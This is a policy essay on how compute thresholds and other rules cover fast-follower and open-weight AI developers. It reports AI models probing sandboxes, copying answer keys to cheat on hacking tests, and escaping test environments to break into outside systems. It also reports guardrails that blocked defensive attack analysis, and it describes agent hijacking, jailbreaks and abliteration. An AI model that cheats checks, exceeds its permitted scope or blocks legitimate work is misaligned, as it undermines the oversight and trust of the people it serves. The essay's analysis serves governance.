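New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two figures as California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and large ones must also file a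 disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Over 10^26 operations required | Over 10^26 operations required |
| Other routes to coverage | Tested capability, or designation by the Commission | None | None |
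| Company test | None | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Geographical scope | Models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is | Definitions do not mention the developer's location | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

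Developers can come under Europe's stricter rules by crossing a compute threshold or in other ways. The California and New York laws cover only developers that cross a compute threshold, so a follower that trains efficiently enough to stay below it is outside both laws, no matter how capable its model is.

### Calculating a model's training compute

For each token of training text, a neural network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Its training compute is therefore roughly

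C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the correct value of P is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

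That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's and New York's. Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, wrongly putting V3 above the EU's threshold.

The guidelines also offer a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which can each perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This method also gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged a realistic 33% of that speed. Developers may use either method, provided they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%.

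V3 would still face some European rules. The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and developers of such models have lighter duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source releases. But without a capability finding or a designation, V3 would not be subject to the duties on dangerous capabilities. R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, would have crossed 10^25 FLOP only if the extra training had taken about twice as much compute as training V3.

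The hardware method also gives a rough answer for Meituan, a follower from 2026. If each of the 50,000 Chinese chips in its reported training cluster was worth half an H100 and ran at 30% of its peak speed, the cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 days and 10^26 after about five months. Meituan's model is therefore probably above the European threshold, but it could easily be below the American ones.

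### What the compute count leaves out

Distillation can add a lot of capability while adding very little compute that counts toward legal thresholds. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. Developers must count the compute used to generate any private training data, including answers they discarded, but this adds little. Suppose a follower trains a model with 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of a leader's answers, about as many as Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected from Claude. If the leader's model has 100 billion active parameters, generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training on them takes about the same amount. The total is about 0.4% of the EU's threshold.

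New York's legislators tried to address this in their original bill, which also covered models that a developer had made by distilling a frontier model. The bill defined distillation narrowly as supervised learning that gives a smaller model similar abilities to a larger one. A follower could have avoided the definition by training a model as large as its teacher, or by using the teacher only to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The bill's main duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amended law has no distillation clause.

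Compute used to answer users' questions does not count towards any of the thresholds. A developer can let a released model reason for 100 times as many tokens before it answers, or run many copies and pick the best result, without increasing its training compute. A threshold set when models answered immediately therefore exempts more capable models than its drafters probably intended.

All three laws count a developer's further training of its own model, so a model can cross the threshold after release. They are less likely to cover a company that modifies someone else's model. California and New York appear to treat a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Under that reading, Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot base model, would have to do that much training itself to qualify.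 Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

### Compute as a first filter

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which developers can estimate before training begins. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities takes specialists far longer, so it makes sense to use a quick calculation to decide which models to test. A developer that thinks the criterion unfairly covers its model can ask the Commission for an exemption.

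Pilz and colleagues write that if the worst risks come from the most capable models, overseeing the largest users of compute will address those risks "at least for a time". That time is short because followers are only months behind. After that, laws that select developers by compute use need another way to cover the models they miss. European law has one, but California and New York law do not.

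By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is a simple measure that developers can predict, but it is hard to verify because outsiders usually depend on the developer's figures. Tested capability is less simple, and nobody can be sure of it before training ends, but anyone with enough hardware can check it for an open-weight model.

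Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes the more thorough change of regulating the company rather than each model, using a trigger such as the company's total spending on AI research and development. Such rules could cover dangers that arise before a model is released, such as when a company uses a powerful model internally or protects its weights poorly. A developer also could not escape the rules by moving compute from training to inference.

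Company-based rules that apply above a spending threshold suit leading developers better than followers. MiniMax and Z.ai spend so much less on compute than Anthropic that a threshold designed for companies like Anthropic would probably miss both. Lowering it enough to cover them would also cover many companies that only build products on other developers' models, unless the law carefully defined which spending counts. Company-based rules could replace compute thresholds for leaders, but the law would still need a capability test to cover followers.

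### Whether the threshold should rise with the frontier

In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, but the figure was still the same in the official text of July 2026.

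Raising the threshold would let regulators concentrate on the newest models, but it would release followers from the rules sooner. Suppose a leader first reaches a dangerous capability with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for that capability then falls by a factor a each year. A follower can reach it without crossing a fixed threshold T after

t = ln(2 × 10^26 / T) / ln a

years. If the threshold instead rises fivefold a year, as fast as the largest training runs have grown, the divisor becomes ln(5a). The table gives the results in months for a slow and a fast rate of software progress.

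| Threshold | Compute needed falls 3× a year | Compute needed falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 33 months | 16 months |
| Rising fivefold a year from 10^25 | 13 months | 9 months |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Rising fivefold a year from 10^26 | 3 months | 2 months |

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Many of them will be ordinary, and regulators will have less time for a leader's newest model, which may have dangers that nobody has seen before. A rising threshold avoids this problem but misses followers just as they acquire capabilities that governments already know to be dangerous. To cover a given capability permanently, a threshold would have to fall each year, until it reached universities and hobbyists.

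The EU's capability test has a weakness similar to that of a rising threshold. The Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models at the time, not against a fixed level. A follower six months behind could therefore argue that its model does not qualify, even if it can do what alarmed governments six months earlier. Regulators could still designate the model if they noticed it.

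A better arrangement would combine a compute threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute with fixed tests for known dangers. The threshold would direct regulators' attention to models that might have new capabilities. Under the tests, if a government decided that a certain level of hacking ability was dangerous, the rules would cover every later model that reached it, however little compute its developer had used. Regulators could retire a test once defences had made the capability harmless.

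### Pre-release review and export controls in June 2026

The US federal government has moved towards basing oversight on a model's capabilities, without passing a general law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Hogue-Spears explains that the order also called for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

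Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. According to American Action Forum, the administration was worried about the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

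OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Still, the two episodes gave developers a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary framework, since they now knew the government could interrupt a release.

The same pressure could work on American followers such as Meta or xAI if their models scored high enough on the cyber benchmark. It has little effect on foreign followers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a week after the wider release of GPT-5.6, and the US government had no comparable way to delay it. Export controls, which can keep American models from foreign users, cannot stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model.

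### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three proposals in Congress would give federal oversight a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had been enacted by 4 December.

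| Proposal | Main backer | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican among its supporters | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

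All three target developers of frontier AI. Whether they would reach a developer six months behind depends on how far below the frontier the regulator sets the threshold, a choice the EU and California also face. A capability test would cover more fast followers than California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Some of these powers would work better abroad than others. A requirement for approval could stop American cloud companies from offering an unapproved Chinese model, but users could still download its weights from a foreign website. Government evaluators could work in OpenAI's offices, but they would need Beijing's consent to work in Moonshot's. Among foreign developers, liability would matter mainly to those with assets or customers in the United States. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at their present pace followers would match today's best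 models well before then.

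## Overseeing followers abroad and models anyone can download

American and European regulators face two difficulties with a company like Moonshot. It is based in Beijing, so they can't inspect its offices or compel its staff to answer questions. It also publishes its models' weights, and nobody, including Moonshot and the Chinese government, can recall the copies people have downloaded. Either can occur without the other. ByteDance runs its Doubao chatbot on its own servers, so Beijing could order the company to switch it off. Nvidia has to obey American law, but it cannot take back the Nemotron models it has published.

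### Which safeguards still work

| Safeguard | If the developer is abroad | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before release | Works if the developer wants access to the market | Works if it comes before publication |
| Monitoring users for misuse | Depends on the developer | Works only at companies that host the model |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Depends on the developer | Users can remove it |
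| Training a model to resist hijacking | Depends on the developer | Works, since users want to keep it |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Other governments can only try to block it locally | Impossible |
| Independent testing after release | Testers need an account with the developer | Anyone with the hardware can do it |
| Software fixes, DNA screening and other defences | Unaffected | Unaffected |

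A bank that runs a downloaded model has a strong reason to keep the model's resistance to agent hijacking, because that resistance protects the bank. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's instructions. Refusals protect other people by restricting the user, so a criminal may want to remove them, for example through "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing.

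Public weights also make it easier for a foreign regulator to test a model. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's permission. If the model had been closed, CAISI would have had to send its private test questions to a service Z.ai controlled, and Z.ai could have refused to answer them.

### What tests show about followers' safeguards

DeepSeek's early models had weak protection against both jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested them in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, even DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American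 models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did better. The table gives the main results from CAISI.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 31 publicly known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that software tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
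| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most, even when testers used a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks in exploit development | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 refused when a user stated a criminal purpose, but it would build an attack for someone who gave no reason, so its refusals stop, at most, criminals who reveal their intent. Kimi K3 was no stricter. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in any of their tests.

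CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. This comparison is right for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but less fair for judging how carefully Z.ai trained its model. GLM-5.2 shows that a follower can make a model that is hard to hijack and still publish its weights, but two models from different companies do not show that Chinese developers as a group are improving.

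Followers' own reporting on safety is patchy. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards. Two months later it published cyber results for GLM-5.3, but these measured the model's capabilities and didn't cover what it would refuse to do.

### Kimi K3's reported escape

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. All the reports are based on a blog post that Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, published on 7 August. Frontier was testing K3's defensive skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had built the sandbox with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) summarises Frontier's account, in which K3 probed the network, found it could reach the code-sharing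 site GitHub, downloaded the answer key and read the solution.

"Escape" is a strong word for what K3 did. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), the sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a short list needed for maintaining software packages, including GitHub. So K3 used an ordinary command over a connection that the testers had left open.

AISI, which took no part in the test, blamed Frontier's configuration of the tool and said the company had offered no evidence for its claims, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a leak but told Wired, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that K3's use of it suggested the model "doesn't have the same internal guardrails". Moonshot declined to comment to a Chinese newspaper. Frontier is therefore the only source for what K3 did,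 though its account is plausible because American models behave in the same way.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that looking for solutions online was a common method. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. Frontier described one episode of cheating by K3 but gave no rate, so it is unknown whether K3 cheats more than these models.

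The incidents involving leading developers' models that summer were more serious. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In late July, AISI also found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

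Singer argues that K3 is still the greater worry because it is already public, while the American models were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing. Anthropic confirms that its models ran without the cyber safeguards in its released products. Singer is right about availability, since anyone can run K3 exactly as Frontier did. But the episode doesn't show that K3 is less restrained than an American model under the same conditions, and on the published evidence K3 did less harm.

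The developers' responses differed more than their models' behaviour did. OpenAI published an account of tests in which its models had exceeded their permitted scope. Anthropic did the same for its incidents and gave METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. Both companies were explaining break-ins at other organisations, so they faced far more pressure than Moonshot did over a copied answer key. Still, outsiders learned much more about what had gone wrong at the two American companies than at Moonshot.

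### China's rules for its own developers

China's government is the only one with full authority over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and it already supervises them closely in some respects. Regulators require security assessments for public chatbots and collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls during inspections, according to Hogue-Spears.

China's government can change AI products quickly when it wants to. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced that they would disable custom agents in Doubao and Qwen by 15 July, the day the rules took effect. The rules affected two of the country's most popular AI apps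 within about three months.

China has no comparable requirement for models that are good at hacking. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, names loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers that people can operate, but it is only guidance. Chinese companies have also made some voluntary promises. For example, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend its existing content assessments to cover dangerous capabilities without a new kind of law. It would mainly need standards that specify which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence developers must provide.

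Chinese courts offer another possible check. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes guidance from the Supreme People's Court that makes providers of generative AI services liable only if they were at fault. Official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Someone harmed by an open-weight model would still have to show that its developer had been careless, which could be hard if someone else had removed the safeguards.

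### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a ban on some and a licence requirement for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

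The draft is much less strict about ordinary commercial models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces. It also excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software on their own.

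The exclusion leaves a large gap in the safety protections, because a model that writes malicious software becomes harder to control once it is public, which is when the rules would stop applying. The size of that gap depends largely on how the final version treats the first publication of a new model. The offer of simpler licensing suggests that some open-source releases would still need approval, which would give Beijing a chance to stop a dangerous one. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and in the meantime exporters must register certain transfers.

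Chinese officials have also discussed going further by limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, in closed-door talks since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping future models inside China, and officials had not chosen one. Hogue-Spears expects open-weight releases to be the hardest decision, because publishing weights has been China's most successful way of winning users abroad.

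Tighter Chinese rules would probably give other countries more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, whatever Beijing's motives. They would also make Chinese models harder for foreigners to examine. CAISI could not have tested GLM-5.2 as it did if Z.ai had kept the weights in China.

### What other governments can do

Governments can put pressure on a foreign developer most directly by limiting its access to their market. The EU's powers to restrict models and fine developers matter to Alibaba, which sells cloud services internationally, but much less to a start-up that gives its models away. A developer can also exclude a whole region from its licence, as Tencent did with the European Union, and so avoid some duties even though people there can still download its weights. Sanctions would do more harm to a developer, since they could cut it off from chips and suppliers, but they would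 also strain diplomatic relations. In October, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's objections.

Bans on government use, such as the order to remove DeepSeek from American civilian agencies, protect the government's own data and systems but do nothing about criminals who download the same model. They also give the developer little reason to make the model safer, because a ban based on nationality applies however safe it is. A purchasing standard that any developer could meet would be more useful, because companies that wanted government customers would have to show, for example, that their agents resist hijacking. But buyers would mostly ask for safeguards that protect themselves, not for models that refuse to help users harm others.

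Duties on hosting companies would reach far more users. Because Kimi K3 needs a whole server of AI chips, most people have to use it through a company that runs it for them. That company can see their requests, so a law could require it to filter dangerous ones and report suspicious customers, much as OpenAI does for its own models.

A determined criminal could instead rent a whole server and install the model privately. The cloud provider could still check the customer's identity, but it usually wouldn't see the requests. Both kinds of duty become less effective over time, because smaller models eventually match K3 and run on a single gaming card. They also apply only within the country that imposes them, so a host elsewhere could offer the same model without filters. Hosting rules therefore give defenders extra months, which may be enough to fix software flaws but not to build slower defences.

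Public institutes can test any model once its weights are available, and sometimes before. Moonshot released K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. The institutes had no power to delay the release of the weights, but if K3 had been as good at exploits as the best American models, defenders would have had a few days' warning from a source they could trust.

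That trust depends on the institutes publishing what they find. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In his letter, he noted that the administration had told CAISI to study this in its own AI Action Plan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI reported that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda.

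Khanna's complaint is therefore accurate about GLM-5.2, though the letter does not establish why CAISI changed course. The Action Plan called for publication "as appropriate", which allows discretion. Khanna also asked the secretary to explain reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing other assessments, and noted that the agency had lost two directors since April. The reports of blocked assessments matter more for safety than the missing propaganda results. An institute that publishes only what its government likes can't warn anyone reliably, and foreign developers would have good reason to dismiss its findings.

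Khanna's letter also presented a disputed report as fact. Six days after Frontier's post, it stated that K3 had "escaped a testing environment", without mentioning AISI's objection.

Governments could also help followers make their models safer. AISI already gives away its testing software, and leading companies could share methods of resisting hijacking without revealing how they make models more capable. The most valuable methods for open-weight models would be those that users can't easily undo. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, abliteration can't release that knowledge, and someone would have to add it through further training. The same approach works badly for hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to repair software is also useful for breaking it.

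This kind of help doesn't require authority over the developer, but the developer has to want it. Followers have some interest in better protection against hijacking because their customers want it, but less interest in safeguards that make a model worse at anything customers might pay for.

### International agreements

Agreements between governments could in principle reach followers that no single regulator can. The ones reached or proposed in 2026 contain few firm duties.

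| Agreement | Who takes part | What it asks of followers |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments | No published duties for companies |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Britain will seek agreement through the G20 in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, if countries agree |

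The dialogue between Washington and Beijing has the right members, because together they have authority over all the leaders and most of the fast followers. AsiaOne reports that they have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The incident channel could be useful if a closed Chinese model broke into an American network, since Beijing could ask the developer for its records. With an open-weight model, there may be no records, and the attacker could be anyone who had downloaded it, in either country or elsewhere.

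France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It mostly binds companies that were already cooperating, and lets them decide when outside testing is appropriate.

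Britain's proposal, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), could have broader membership. The G20 includes the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea, the home countries of almost all the developers discussed here, but a group that large tends to agree only on general principles. The part on disclosing incidents looks the most achievable because it would not require any country to slow its companies down. It would also address a weakness in current oversight, since Moonshot has no international duty to explain what its models do.

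### Should governments restrict open weights?

Supporters of restrictions point out that publishing a model is permanent, so one company's decision affects everyone else. In July, AISI warned that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking capabilities became available without the same safeguards (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks and refused none of the tasks. If each new generation is more dangerous than the last, a government that waits for proof that a model has caused serious harm will be too late to do anything about that model.

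Opponents can point to a case where an open-weight model helped defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems in July, American models' guardrails hindered the work, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Analysing an attack involves much of the same code and many of the same questions as carrying one out, so a cautious closed model may refuse to help with either. Companies such as Anthropic can give trusted defenders special access, as in Project Glasswing, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

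Researchers also need weights to study how models work and to repeat one another's experiments. Chan stresses that open-weight models offer businesses lower prices and greater control, because a company can adapt a model to its own data without sending that data to the developer. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that British start-ups need cheap open-weight models to compete with established companies. It cites an estimate from the investment firm a16z that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The firm has a stake in such start-ups, and the figure leaves out those that use only closed models, but a sudden ban would still be disruptive.

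The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. A ban on using Chinese models would restrict law-abiding companies such as Airbnb and Hugging Face but do little to stop ransomware gangs, so most of the benefits would be lost while most of the danger remained. A ban on publishing weights would be more effective against misuse, but the United States can impose one only on its own developers. If it did, companies that wanted open-weight models would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

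A temporary delay looks more promising than either ban. Developers would first offer a highly capable model through their own monitored service, and publish the weights only after defenders had time to use it. Some followers already delay the weights briefly. K3's were due 11 days after the model's release, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. A three-month delay would be far more useful to an organisation that updates its systems every quarter. Researchers and start-ups would still get the weights eventually.

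Delaying a model's release gives defenders extra time until the delay ends or another developer publishes an equally capable model, whichever comes first. If Moonshot waits 90 days but Z.ai publishes a similar model after 30, defenders gain only 30 days, and Moonshot loses users by waiting the other 60 without helping defenders. So a delay works only if all the leading open-weight developers accept it. Most of them are Chinese, and only Beijing could require them to do so.
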